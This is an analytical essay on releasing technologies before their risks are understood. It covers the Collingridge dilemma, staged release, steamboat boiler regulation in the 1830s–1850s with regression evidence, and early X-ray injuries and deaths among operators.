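# Releasing powerful technology before its risks are understood: the historical record and the case for staged release

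## The claim and how it can be tested

A new technology usually spreads because somebody shows that it does something valuable. Such a capability demonstration might be a steamboat travelling upriver against the current, or a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) producing a working program. Adoption often starts before anyone knows how the technology harms people or how to prevent that harm. The *safety lag* is the time between wide use and the first safeguards that measurably reduce the harm. *Early users* are the people and organisations that use the technology during the lag, and anyone exposed to it without using it. Under *staged release*, a maker offers the technology in steps and checks for harm between steps.

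The strong form of the claim is that capabilities regularly advance faster than safety, and that early users are harmed as a result. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, applied the idea to AI in February 2026, when he called the gap between technical progress and effective safeguards "a critical challenge" in AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. Wray (2026) wrote more bluntly in *AI companies shouldn’t wait for failure to build safeguards* that safety "too often becomes urgent only after something goes wrong".

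The weak form is that this happens often enough to plan for, which is much easier to defend. Suppose a fraction *p* of new technologies have a serious hidden harm, staging would avert losses *L* in those cases, and the delay from staging always loses benefits worth *C*. Staging is worthwhile on average whenever *pL* is greater than *C*. If one technology in ten has such a harm, the losses averted in that case must be more than ten times the benefits lost to each delay. A long run of technologies that were safe from the start would refute the strong form, but the weak form could still hold if the exceptions were harmful enough.

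### Why usefulness shows before harm

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law, writes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that the benefits of an innovation tend to be "anticipated, concrete, immediate, and privately allocable", while its harms tend to be "unanticipated, diffuse, delayed, and collective". Part of the reason is that one successful voyage proves a ship can make the trip but doesn't prove the ship is safe. If a machine kills one user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90 per cent chance of ending without a death. It takes roughly 30,000 users to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

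A trial cannot detect harm that appears only after it ends, however many people take part. A one-year trial, for example, will miss a cancer that takes twenty years to appear. Harm to strangers is also easy to miss, because neither the buyer nor the seller feels it. Wittasek (2026), in *The Car Was Sold as Freedom. AI Was Sold With a Warning*, reports 39,254 deaths on American roads in 2024, including 7,080 pedestrians.

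Companies also have a financial incentive to release early, because they earn from the first sale but pay for the harm only if victims sue, customers leave or a government steps in. When a company first advertised a car to Americans, in 1898, it urged them to "Dispense With a Horse". Wittasek, a fire protection engineer, found no company in the early car, aircraft, electric light, boiler or lift industries that began by warning the public about its own product. He treats AI as the exception. In May 2023 the heads of three of the largest AI companies signed a statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

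The incentive can change, though. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), safety and risk have become a leading obstacle to adopting AI, especially agents, which are AI models connected to tools that let them act as well as answer. A seller whose customers hesitate has a reason to work on safety before the first accident. That reason is weaker when customers cannot see the risk or when someone else will bear it.

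### The Collingridge dilemma

The best-known account of the problem is in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes its central passage. Early in a technology's life, when people can still control it, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow".

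Collingridge's own example was the car. In 1908 a government could have changed the design and use of cars with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but change had become very hard. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, reconstructs the argument as a choice between two failures. A society can try to control a technology by prediction and fail because its predictions are unreliable, or wait and react, and fail because the technology has become rigid. The rigidity comes from interdependence. Roads, suburbs, refineries and jobs grow up around the car, so changing the car means changing them too. Parson adds a political cause, since people who profit from a technology organise to defend it.

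Collingridge gave up on prediction but did not conclude that control was hopeless. He advised decision-makers to prefer choices that are easy to correct, where people discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and can undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs he used to identify inflexible technologies, including long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure. Staged release follows his advice because a small first step costs less to reverse than a full launch.

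Croy raises a good objection to this remedy. Keeping a technology easy to correct costs money, and a developer has to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, then nobody could work out the cost of monitoring it either, so a developer advised to stay flexible could not have known how flexible to be. Croy avoids this problem by arguing that knowledge is a matter of degree. Forecasts about the electric car in 1990 were far better than forecasts about the car in 1908, because much of the technology was familiar. Collingridge partly allowed for this. As Genus and Stirling read him, people who know little about a particular new technology may still avoid big mistakes by studying a class of similar decisions. The main reason to study old cases is that they provide a rough estimate of *p* and *L* when we can't get one from the new technology itself.

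Parson thinks that experience since 1980 refutes the extreme version of the dilemma, in which adequate control is impossible. Many new machines cause harm in familiar ways, such as through smoke or toxic waste, which regulators can recognise even when the machine is unfamiliar. In nuclear power and civil aviation the risks were harder to calculate, but a small number of competent operators could build in several layers of protection. Collingridge saw nuclear power as the clearest instance of his dilemma, yet the one large failure of a commercial reactor in the United States, at Three Mile Island in 1979, has a projected death toll of zero. Parson draws only cautious conclusions from this, because a few decades without catastrophe are weak evidence about very rare events.

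Parson argues that the dilemma is worse when scientists discover a new way that a product causes harm after it is already in wide use. The standard example is chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerant and aerosol gases that turned out to destroy ozone. The dilemma is also worse when a technology is so general that its risks depend on how people choose to use it. Parson counts artificial intelligence among the technologies that are hard even to define for the purpose of controlling them.

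The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written with guidance from more than 100 experts, restates the problem for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm, but acting too early may entrench measures that do not work. The second risk adds to Collingridge's argument, since he worried mostly about technologies becoming entrenched rather than safeguards.

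### Four questions for each case

To test the claim, one has to ask the same things of a boiler and of a language model. There is a precedent in the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of fourteen histories of environmental and health hazards. The European Environment Agency asked its authors to date the early warnings, to analyse how people used or neglected them, and to describe the resulting costs and benefits, including how these fell on different groups and at different times. Four questions serve a similar purpose for the release of technology:

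- When did wide use begin, and when did effective safeguards arrive?
- Who bore the harm, and had they agreed to the risk?
- Did harm per use fall, even where total harm rose?
- What closed the gap: learning by users, research, liability, law, or the maker's own work?

Both the start and the end of a safety lag need careful dating. Counting from a technology's first demonstration rather than its wide use would overstate the lag, because a maker can work on safety while turning a crude prototype into a product. AI Impacts' *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* points out that most milestones have little practical value when first reached. For example, the first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable failed completely after three weeks.

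A safety lag ends when harm measurably falls, whoever brought that about. The date of the first law cannot mark that point, because engineers may reduce the harm before any parliament acts, and a law may change nothing. Two related terms describe institutional delay instead. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) explains that legal scholars use "pacing problem" for the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology, and *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) uses "governance lag" for the widening gap between the deployment of AI-driven robots and the response of public institutions.

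The date of the first credible warning also matters. The European Environment Agency found cases in which nobody could have foreseen the harm, and others in which people clearly ignored early warnings and even "loud and late" ones. Staged release can reduce ignorance by producing evidence sooner, but it helps much less when people already have the evidence and do not act on it.

Wittasek reports that 32 of the roughly 230 pilots who flew for the first American airmail service were killed. They had at least taken a job they could see was dangerous, whereas a pedestrian killed by a car had made no such choice. Many people fall between these cases because they choose to use a product without knowing what it may do to them, and it would be a stretch to say that they agreed to the risk.

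The question about harm per use is needed because totals mislead. Total harm is the number of uses multiplied by the average harm per use. If journeys increase tenfold while deaths per journey fall by 80 per cent, twice as many people die, although each journey is five times safer. Parson describes pollution control as a race between growth and cleaner technology: people put millions of dirty cars on the road first and cleaned them up afterwards, and the technology has roughly kept pace. Making a technology safer or more efficient can also encourage people to use it more. Drivers whose cars burn less fuel drive more, which cancels up to a third of the fuel saved.

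Evidence about AI often doesn't include how much people used it. Wray cites Stanford University's count of documented AI incidents, which rose 55 per cent, from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Without knowing how much AI use grew and how much more diligently people reported incidents, we cannot tell whether a typical use became more or less dangerous.

One proposed way to close the gap is engineering by the companies themselves. According to Maynard (2026), in *Late Lessons, Jensen Huang and AI*, Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein in September 2026 that AI safety is an engineering problem which the companies building AI are well placed to solve. Past cases can help test this claim. If makers usually closed the gap on their own, outside pressure may add little beyond delay, but if they mostly did so after lawsuits or legislation, Huang's confidence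 needs more support. The causes will often be hard to separate, since a law may require what good engineers were already doing, which makes a later fall in deaths weaker evidence that the law worked.

### Ways of staging a release

Staging by size means releasing a smaller or weaker version first, such as an engine that runs at lower pressure. It works well if harm grows steadily with power, but badly if a new kind of harm appears only in the full version. Staging by approved users, or restricted access, limits the technology at first to people the maker has vetted. These users may be better at recognising and reporting faults, but they may also be more careful than the general public, in which case their good record is a poor guide to what will happen after wider release.

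A maker can also stage a release by place, starting in one city or a few hospitals. Harm is easier to measure this way because the places still waiting serve as a comparison. This is little use for technology that crosses borders as easily as software does. Staging by function means withholding the more dangerous actions at first. For example, an AI agent might be able to read a user's email for some months before it can send any.

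These methods can be combined. Long before they had an aircraft to sell, the Wright brothers worked on control in gliders without engines. They sometimes flew the gliders from the ground like kites, and kept low over soft sand when they went up themselves. They limited both function and place, and learned from each step before taking the next.

Staged release does little good if nobody looks for harm between stages or if the maker cannot reverse a stage. A company can withdraw an online service overnight, but it cannot recall an AI model's trained parameters once it has published them, because anyone may have a copy.

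### Why a list of disasters proves little

A list of technologies that hurt their early users doesn't show how common such harm was. Suppose a historian lists seven. If only ten technologies of comparable power came into use over the same period, the strong form of the claim looks right. If seven hundred did, the strong form is wrong, and whether the weak form holds depends on how bad the harm from the seven was.

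Most of the well-known collections have this defect. The European Environment Agency drew its 2001 histories from known hazards, so a case had to involve harm to be included. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter in the same project, Hansen and Tickner examine 88 alleged false alarms and acknowledge that in most of the project's cases, warnings existed and nobody took preventive action. Cases of successful caution are easy to overlook because a prevented accident leaves no wreckage and leads to no inquiry. A fair test requires searching for these cases, and for cases where the feared harm never existed.

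Cases picked for their bad outcomes can show how a lag ended and who was harmed in the meantime, but not how common such lags are. They are also not the only evidence. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) observe that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm. They recommend using historical comparison alongside modelling and adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, and they warn that no two technological changes are entirely parallel.

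How much weight the older cases deserve for AI depends partly on what sort of thing AI is. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor class it with electricity and the internet, which would make the history of earlier technologies a reasonable guide. They argue against treating AI as something closer to a separate species, autonomous and potentially superintelligent. On that view, AI is much less comparable to a boiler, which has no goals of its own.

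## Steamboat boilers in the United States, 1816–1860

Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat on the Hudson in 1807. In January 1812 the steamboat *New Orleans* reached the city of New Orleans after a voyage from Pittsburgh down the Ohio and Mississippi. According to White's *Blood and Steam* (2019), people in the towns along the way never expected to see it again, yet within twenty years the economy of every river town on the Mississippi relied on steamboats.

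The first deadly boiler explosion on an American steamboat occurred in June 1816, when the *Washington*, on its trial run near Marietta, Ohio, threw scalding water over its crew, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. A year later Philadelphia's city council asked a panel for advice on boiler explosions. The panel could not explain why boilers exploded, but it recommended testing them and fitting two safety valves, one locked so that the crew could not tamper with it. The state legislature ignored the advice. Congress enacted versions of both measures 35 years later, in 1852. By then traffic on the western rivers (the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries) had reached about two billion person-miles a year, 40 times the level of 1825.

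### Why boilers burst

A large western steamboat carried up to seven cylindrical boilers side by side, each about 32 feet long, with a fire at one end and two flues running through the water. The high-pressure engines were crude, but they suited a region with plenty of fuel and little capital or skill. Water kept the metal cool, so a boiler was safe only while water covered the flues.

*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) explains that before the late 1840s, the pump that fed the boilers usually ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped at a landing. The crew kept the fires burning, because raising steam again at every stop would have wasted time. The water kept boiling away without being replaced, and if the level fell far enough, the fire heated metal no longer covered by water and weakened it until it gave way. Explosions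 therefore happened overwhelmingly at or near docks.

The *Helen McGregor* blew up in February 1830 while preparing to leave the Memphis waterfront, killing perhaps sixty people. In December 1850 the *Knoxville* exploded at a New Orleans wharf. According to a captain moored nearby, whose account is retold in *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008), one of the boilers flew through the cabin of the next boat and landed in the ladies' cabin of another, endangering people on both.

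Besides low water, excessive steam pressure could also cause explosions. An engineer in a hurry could raise the pressure by tampering with the safety valve, which otherwise let off the excess. Before the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, several onlookers thought its steam pressure was unusually high. Its captain wanted to protect the boat's reputation as the fastest on the river.

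The remedy for low water in the boilers was a pump that worked independently of the main shaft. River men called it the "doctor" because it cured their ills. It came into widespread use only in the years just before 1852. Ignorance explains only part of the delay. An 1832 bill would have made it illegal to build up steam at a stop without an adequate supply of water, but Congress did not pass it.

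### The Franklin Institute experiments

River engineers knew from experience that low water and explosions went together, but they did not know why. According to one popular theory, water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen then exploded. According to another, fresh water entering a boiler full of very hot steam flashed into vapour so fast that it burst the shell. If so, the danger lay in refilling a dry boiler rather than in letting it run dry. Western steamboat men also believed that only a sudden jump in pressure could cause an explosion.

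After the loss of the *Helen McGregor*, the House of Representatives told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate. He paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a young Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, at an initially estimated cost of about $1,500. Historians regard the payment as the first federal grant for scientific research.

Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, tested theories of why boilers exploded. They built a glass boiler fourteen inches long, with thermometers and a gauge, and a larger iron one inside a brick furnace. When they injected water into hot steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further as they added more water. They showed that water did not break down into hydrogen and oxygen inside a boiler. In an abandoned quarry they fed steam gradually into a test boiler until it burst, which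 showed that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a quick one. They also found that metal out of contact with water grew weaker as it repeatedly heated and cooled.

Bache's team also examined safety devices. French law required steamboats to carry fusible alloys, metal mixtures that melt at a chosen temperature to trigger an alarm or open a vent. The team found that steam pressure could force out some of the alloy's ingredients, making it unreliable. Bache proposed enclosing the alloy in a tube that would conduct heat to it while shielding it from the pressure.

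The institute reported in 1836 and 1837, recommending a system of inspection, minimum standards for equipment and crews, and penalties for breaking the rules. Hardly anyone on the rivers read the report, which appeared in the institute's journal and in a separate printing of 500 copies. The findings reached a wider public only in 1849, when the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a study containing long abstracts of them. Even then, they did not reach everyone who needed them. On the day the *Knoxville* exploded, a boy had come aboard selling a pamphlet about boiler explosions. The boat's engineer replied that he understood his business and had no use for such books.

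### The acts of 1838 and 1852

In March 1840 the Senate Committee on Commerce summarised a serious argument against regulation: owners would not neglect safety because they would suffer from an accident themselves, and captains, pilots and engineers had their own lives at stake. But wanting to avoid an explosion helps only if people know how to avoid one. The *Knoxville*'s engineer had good reason to prevent an explosion and thought he knew how.

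The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House resisted it until the *Moselle* exploded that April. In July, Congress passed its *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. The act required owners to have their boilers inspected every six months but specified no test. An inspector only had to certify his "opinion" that the boilers were sound and fit for use. The owner paid him $5 for each inspection, his only income from the work, so a strict inspector risked losing business. Langlois and colleagues describe many inspections as perfunctory or fraudulent, and consider even a thorough visual check essentially useless without a pressure test.

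Other parts of the act applied only after someone had been hurt. A crew member whose negligence killed a passenger could face ten years' hard labour. In a civil suit, the explosion counted as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay damages. The act also required crews to open the safety valve whenever a boat stopped. This kept the pressure down but did not refill the boiler, and because escaping steam carries water away with it, the rule may have made low water more likely.

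Congress's amending act of August 1852 was far more specific. It required inspectors to give each boiler a yearly hydrostatic test, filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure. A boiler that fails this test does far less damage than one that fails when full of steam. For a new boiler of standard size and good quarter-inch iron, the working limit was 110 pounds per square inch and the test pressure 165. Inspectors rated other boilers by comparing their strength with this standard.

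The act also addressed low water by requiring every boat to have a supply that could keep the water four inches above the flues, "whether such vessel is in motion or not", which a shaft-driven pump could not do alone. An engineer who let the level fall below three inches faced a $100 fine, and six to eighteen months in prison if an explosion followed. Engineers and pilots needed a yearly licence, which inspectors could revoke for negligence or lack of skill.

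Inspectors no longer depended on owners for their pay. Under the act, owners paid the Treasury $20 to $35 a year for inspections, and the Treasury paid inspectors fixed salaries. An inspector who accepted any other fee lost his post. Langlois and colleagues write that the government took over the cost of inspections from the owners, but the text of the act contradicts this.

The new rules came into force on the western rivers on 1 January 1853. They did not cover ferries, tugs or small canal boats. That August, an engineer who had worked for the act's passage explained why in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*. The drafters had wanted to include these vessels, but opposition from "Mr. Vanderbilt and others" was so strong that they doubted any bill would pass.

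### Was the unregulated system failing?

The historian John G. Burke gave the standard account in "Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power" (1966). According to Burke, Americans at first believed that "the enlightened self-interest of an entrepreneur sufficed to guarantee public safety". Mounting deaths and the efforts of scientists weakened that belief, he argued, and increasingly effective federal laws fixed a failed system. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard student paper, similarly credits the two acts together with a dramatic fall in explosions and deaths.

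Langlois and fellow economists questioned whether the unregulated system had been failing. Earlier historians had counted the dead but lacked a good measure of how much people travelled. Denault combined directories of lost steamboats with estimates of passenger and crew mileage, which made it possible to calculate the harm per person-mile.

President Andrew Jackson had already noticed something odd in 1833. He told Congress that fatal accidents kept becoming more common even though steamboat machinery was getting much better, and he put most of the blame on criminal negligence by crews. Denault's figures suggest another explanation, which a comparison of 1833 with 1850 makes clear:

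- In 1833 passengers travelled 157.9 million miles and crews 99.6 million, or 257.5 million in all. At 0.3301 deaths per million person-miles, about 85 people died.
- In 1850 passengers travelled 1,115.9 million miles and crews 508.4 million, or 1,624.3 million in all. At 0.1576 deaths per million person-miles, about 256 people died.

The risk of dying per mile travelled by steamboat had halved, but people travelled more than six times as many miles, so three times as many died. Deaths varied widely from year to year (only four people died in 1832), but longer periods show the same pattern. The series imply 230 deaths in 1831–1835 and 817 in 1847–1851, while the death rate per person-mile fell by more than a third. Explosions per person-mile fell by about half. The death rate fell less because the average explosion killed more people, probably because boats had become larger and more crowded.

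Langlois and colleagues also write that the risk per mile of dying in a steamboat boiler explosion was of the same order as the risk per mile of dying in a car accident for most of the twentieth century. This comparison understates the danger of steamboat travel because it leaves out deaths from fires and from snags, the sunken trees that tore open hulls.

### What the regressions found

To separate the gradual trend from the effect of the laws, Langlois and colleagues fitted an equation to the 36 yearly observations from 1825 to 1860:

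log(explosions per million person-miles) = constant + *b* × year + effects of fleet age and crowding + *c* × law

Here *law* equals 0 up to 1852 and 1 from 1853 onwards. They estimated *b* at −0.176, which means that the explosion rate fell by about 16 per cent a year (*e* to the power −0.176 is about 0.84), apart from any effect of the 1852 act. They estimated *c* at −1.049, which means that the act cut the rate by about 65 per cent. The estimated cut in deaths was larger, at 83 per cent, but the equation for deaths fits the data much less well. They also tried a variable for the 1838 act and never found a statistically significant effect.

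The 16 per cent figure covers the whole period and controls for the fleet's age and how crowded the boats were. The same kind of equation for 1825–1851 alone gives about 14 per cent a year, and the raw explosion rate fell by about 10 per cent a year. By any of these figures, steamboat travel became much safer before there was an effective law.

They then used the pattern from before the act to project what would have happened without it. The table shows explosions per billion person-miles.

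| Year | Actual | Projected without the act |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1853 | 2.18 | 9.50 |
| 1854 | 4.76 | 8.12 |
| 1855 | 2.89 | 7.50 |
| 1856 | 1.27 | 6.36 |
| 1857 | 1.42 | 5.73 |
| 1858 | 1.80 | 5.58 |
| 1859 | 2.56 | 4.90 |
| 1860 | 2.16 | 3.73 |

Elsewhere in the paper, the actual rates for 1854 and 1856 are 4.29 and 1.15, which are probably the correct ones because they correspond to whole numbers of explosions. Multiplying the projected rates by each year's traffic gives about 131 explosions over the eight years, compared with the 47 that happened.

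The benefit shrank with time. The actual rate was 77 per cent below the projection in 1853 but only 42 per cent below it in 1860. If the projected decline had continued at the same pace, the projected rate would have fallen to the actual 1853 level in about 1864 without any law. On that reading, the act brought progress forward by roughly a decade. This still mattered a great deal to the people who travelled in those years. About 1,190 people died in explosions on the western rivers in the eight years up to 1852, and about 580 in the eight years after, although traffic was more than 70 per cent higher.

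These results come from a first draft, and 36 observations are few for an equation meant to separate several trends. Doctor pumps, clearer glass water gauges, stronger boiler heads and the Franklin Institute's findings all spread in the years around 1850, which makes their effects hard to distinguish from the law's. Langlois and colleagues checked for this by pretending that the law had begun in other years. A start in 1848 or 1850 produced no significant effect, and a start in 1854 or 1856 produced a weaker one than the true date. This makes the act a better explanation than any earlier change, but it cannot fully separate the effect of the act from that of the pumps, especially since the act required boats to have something similar. Ferries and tugs, which the act exempted, might have served as a comparison group, but the paper does not include that comparison.

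They also tested whether the relationships in the equation changed after 1851 and reported a test statistic of 5.31, against a threshold of 2.71. Their own figures give about 3.9, so they seem to have made an arithmetic error, but it doesn't change the result. The finding about the 1838 act is harder to assess, because they published no estimate for it. The data may have been too noisy to reveal a small benefit.

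The death counts are less reliable than the explosion counts. For the *Moselle*, White gives 81 dead, Voulgaris gives 136 in *From Steamboat Inspection Service to U.S. Coast Guard*, and Langlois and colleagues give 151.

### Mechanics, research and law

Conditions on the unregulated rivers were improving, contrary to Burke's account. Most of the early progress probably came from craftsmen who machined shafts more precisely and designed boilers that crews could clean in three hours instead of six. Langlois and colleagues suggest that changes in ownership also helped, because a sole owner gains more from training and supervising a crew than someone with a small share in a boat. The evidence for this is thin. The proportion of boats with five or more owners rose from 24 per cent in 1830 to 32 per cent before falling to 14 per cent in 1860.

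Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have improved safety more than federal regulation did, but their results are stronger evidence for the effect of regulation. None of their equations measures the effect of research, and the explosion rate was falling before the experiments began. The Franklin Institute's clearest influence was on the law, since the 1852 act contained the inspections, standards and penalties it had recommended.

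One device from that research was the Evans safety guard, an automatic alarm that used fusible alloy. The Treasury Department promoted it after 1852 and had put it on hundreds of steamboats by 1855. Bernhardt writes that it apparently did not work well. Engineers called it "humbug" and resented losing control of their machinery, and their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s.

Enforcement was also uneven. In 1853 Scientific American's *Steamboat Inspectors* complained that most boats in one district were still not ready months after the deadline, and that inspectors had been "too free and easy" with owners. The worst explosion came in April 1865, when the *Sultana* blew up near Memphis carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. The boat's legal capacity was 376. A repairman testified that its boiler had needed more work, but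 that the captain had been in too much of a hurry to wait for it. Some estimates put the dead at 1,800.

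## X-rays, 1895–1935

Wilhelm Röntgen, a physicist in Würzburg, discovered X-rays on 8 November 1895 and published his findings at the end of December. He chose not to patent the discovery, and the apparatus was simple: a glass vacuum tube, a source of high voltage, and a photographic plate or fluorescent screen. *Rectification*, a study of an early American radiograph, reports that a Vienna newspaper printed the news on 5 January 1896 and the New York *Sun* two days later. On 27 January a physicist at Yale took what historians generally accept as the first documented deliberate X-ray in the United States.

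Doctors were quick to accept X-rays. Scientists published 1,044 articles on them in the first year, according to *Medical Imaging*. Elizabeth Fleischman, a bookkeeper in San Francisco, borrowed money for a machine and by mid-1896 had opened a laboratory that supplied images to local doctors (Surabhi and Ganti, *Elizabeth Fleischman-Aschheim*, 2025). In an 1896 book review, a reviewer wrote that inventions that once took years to develop now often took as many months (reprinted in *Wisdom from the past*, 1971).

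### Burns and their explanations

The first injuries came almost as quickly. Doll (1995), in *Hazards of ionising radiation*, reports that within three months an experimenter had given himself a bald patch by trying to detect a coin through his head. By the end of the year, many operators had burned their hands. Derham (2026), in *The great Galway x rays case 1904*, reports at least 170 documented burns in the United States by 1900.

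People working with X-rays knew early on that something was hurting them, but they disagreed about what it was. One writer, Bowles, suggested in 1896 that the rays themselves were responsible. Others suspected electric charges, ultraviolet light, ozone, or specks of platinum from the tube. The disagreement mattered because the remedy depended on the cause. If electricity caused the burns, a better generator or an earthed metal screen would prevent them, and an operator could keep using the rays all day.

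Some of the evidence already pointed to the rays as the cause. *The Deep Effects of the "X" Rays*, an article from August 1897, described an experimenter who exposed his stomach to them for about two hours a day. He fell ill, recovered when he stopped, fell ill again when he resumed, and got better once he covered the area with a thin sheet of lead. This didn't prove that the rays were responsible, because lead might also have stopped an electric discharge. A discharge was a less likely explanation in another case, where the patient's chest and belly had faced the tube but the back also reddened, as if the cause had passed right through the body.

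In *A Protest against the Fear of Dermatitis*, a talk to fellow doctors in Denver in February 1898, Stover complained that the public's "unfortunate fear of burns" was hampering surgeons. A local operator had reportedly begun asking patients to sign away any claim for damages, which Stover thought would only alarm them. As evidence of safety, he said he had stood about thirty times for fifteen minutes with his chest a couple of inches from the tube, while others watched his heart on a screen, and had noticed no ill effects. He blamed burns on long exposures, tubes placed too close and, above all, the wrong kind of current. When a colleague told him that the type of generator Stover favoured had caused six or eight burns, he replied that its operators had used the wrong sort of discharge.

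William Rollins was a Boston dentist who designed X-ray equipment in his spare time. In *Burning by Röntgen Rays*, a letter of May 1898, he wrote that if any fact about the rays was well established, it was that they "cannot burn". He had shown that a tube could cause severe burns even when its vacuum was too high for it to produce X-rays. This proved that electricity could burn skin but did not rule out burns from X-rays. He also relied on Nikola Tesla's statement that an earthed aluminium screen prevented burns, and he concluded that anyone who burned a patient was guilty of malpractice.

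Three years later Rollins proved himself wrong in an experiment described in *Notes on X-Light* (1905), a review of his collected papers. He exposed two guinea pigs to X-rays that had first passed through two sheets of aluminium, the outer one earthed, and handled two others the same way without exposing them. The rays burned and killed animals despite the screens. Robert Kienböck had reached the same conclusion from experiments on rats in 1900, and Doll dates its general acceptance to their results. Rollins later recommended that operators use the smallest beam that would cover the area of interest and wear a mask with eyeholes of thick lead glass.

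Anyone with an X-ray tube, some aluminium and four guinea pigs could have done this 1901 experiment in 1896.

People who were wrong about what caused the injuries could still give good advice. In *Röntgen Ray and Its Usefulness*, another talk from February 1898, Preiss associated injuries with the use of induction coils, but he also told operators to stop testing their tubes by looking at the bones of their own hands, a habit that ruined many hands. Stover's preference for short exposures and greater distance would also have reduced the dose. But because he believed a good machine was harmless, he had no reason to limit how often he stood in front of it.

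### How many operators died

*Early X-ray workers* (Kemerink, van Engelshoven and colleagues, 2015) gives the best estimates of what happened to these people. It uses the *Ehrenbuch*, a German memorial book with biographies of 404 people from many countries who died from working with X-rays or radium, and adds eight Dutch victims missing from the book. Almost two-thirds of those with a known profession were doctors. Skin cancer caused 71 per cent of the deaths with a known cause, and leukaemia and other blood disorders caused 20 per cent.

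To turn this list into a risk, Kemerink and colleagues needed the number of people who did the work, which nobody had counted. They estimated it with a method that ecologists use to count fish, called mark and recapture. Suppose that 20 people from the memorial book were working in a country in a certain year. A professional society there has 100 members, 5 of whom are in the book. The society has therefore enrolled a quarter of the people we can identify. If it also enrolled a quarter of everyone else, the country had about 400 X-ray users:

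total users = (people in the book ÷ people in the book who are also members) × all members = (20 ÷ 5) × 100 = 400

With numbers this small, the formula tends to overestimate. Kemerink and colleagues used a standard correction, which would lower the figure in this example to about 350. From real membership lists, they estimated about 270 users in the United States in 1900 and 610 in 1903. Germany had roughly 700 to 1,200 between 1905 and 1908.

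Of the people who started X-ray work in 1896, an estimated 24 per cent in the United States and 13 per cent in Germany eventually died of it. In the United States in 1900–1903, about 118 people a year took up the work, and about 2.5 of each year's beginners eventually died of it, or 2.1 per cent. In Germany in 1905–1908, there were about 220 beginners a year, of whom about 2.8 eventually died of the work, or 1.3 per cent. By 1935 the risk to a beginner was close to zero.

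Kemerink and colleagues call the 1896 figures "somewhat speculative". No membership lists exist for that year, so they assumed that the number of users grew by about the same amount every year. If the excitement of 1896 drew in an unusually large number of beginners, the true risk was lower than estimated. It was also lower if future victims, as the keenest users, were more likely than others to join a society, because the method would then undercount everyone else. If deaths are missing from the memorial book, the risk was higher. Of the people on a reconstructed list of the American Roentgen Ray Society's members in 1900, 15.5 per cent later died of radiation, which suggests that the early danger was real, at least for committed operators. By 1903 the society had more newcomers, and the share was 7.7 per cent.

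The people who made and sold X-ray equipment fared worst. In the German lists, they were 2.8 times as likely as doctors to become victims, probably because they spent so much time testing tubes. Like the steamboat engineers, they had good reason to avoid the danger but misunderstood it.

Doll objects to the name "radiation martyrs", which later generations gave these people. He prefers "victims", because they did not know beforehand what might happen to them. That is true of the first operators but less true of someone who started in 1905, when journals had been reporting burns for nine years and cancers for at least three.

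### Why cancer taught so slowly

X-ray burns usually appeared within days or weeks, on the part of the body that had faced the tube. A single dose of about 2 gray (the modern unit of absorbed radiation) begins to redden the skin, and a high enough dose will injure almost anyone. An operator who burned a hand could therefore change his methods within weeks.

Cancer developed too slowly to warn operators in time. Among X-ray users who died of skin cancer, Kemerink and colleagues found that chronic skin inflammation appeared an average of 8.5 years after they began work, a cancer diagnosis or the loss of a finger came after 19.5 years, and death came after 30. Several operators had believed that they were naturally insensitive to X-rays because they noticed no serious injury for years. Some had reduced their exposure long before the damage showed, and by then stopping work altogether did them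 little good.

The delay between exposure and harm also skews early evidence. In 1911 a German doctor, Hesse, examined the known cases and found an average of nine years from first exposure to cancer and nine and a half to death. These figures were far too low because X-rays were only fifteen years old. A cancer that took thirty years to kill could not yet have killed anyone, so he saw only the fastest cases.

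Delayed harms are harder to detect when a technology spreads quickly. If a harm takes twenty years to appear and the total number of people exposed doubles every five years, only one in sixteen has been exposed long enough to show it, and the absence of harm in the other fifteen can be mistaken for evidence of safety.

In the early 1900s, hospitals in Paris and London began treating children with ringworm, a fungal infection of the scalp, with a dose of X-rays large enough to make their hair fall out. In 1909 a radiologist warned in *The Times* that the treatment might harm the growing brain in ways that would show only later. *Another X-Ray Scare* (1909), a reply in the medical press, dismissed the idea. Its main evidence was that many thousands of children had received the treatment over five or six years without any sign of mental disturbance. It also argued that a dose too small to damage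 the skin could not have "any long delayed result, injurious or otherwise".

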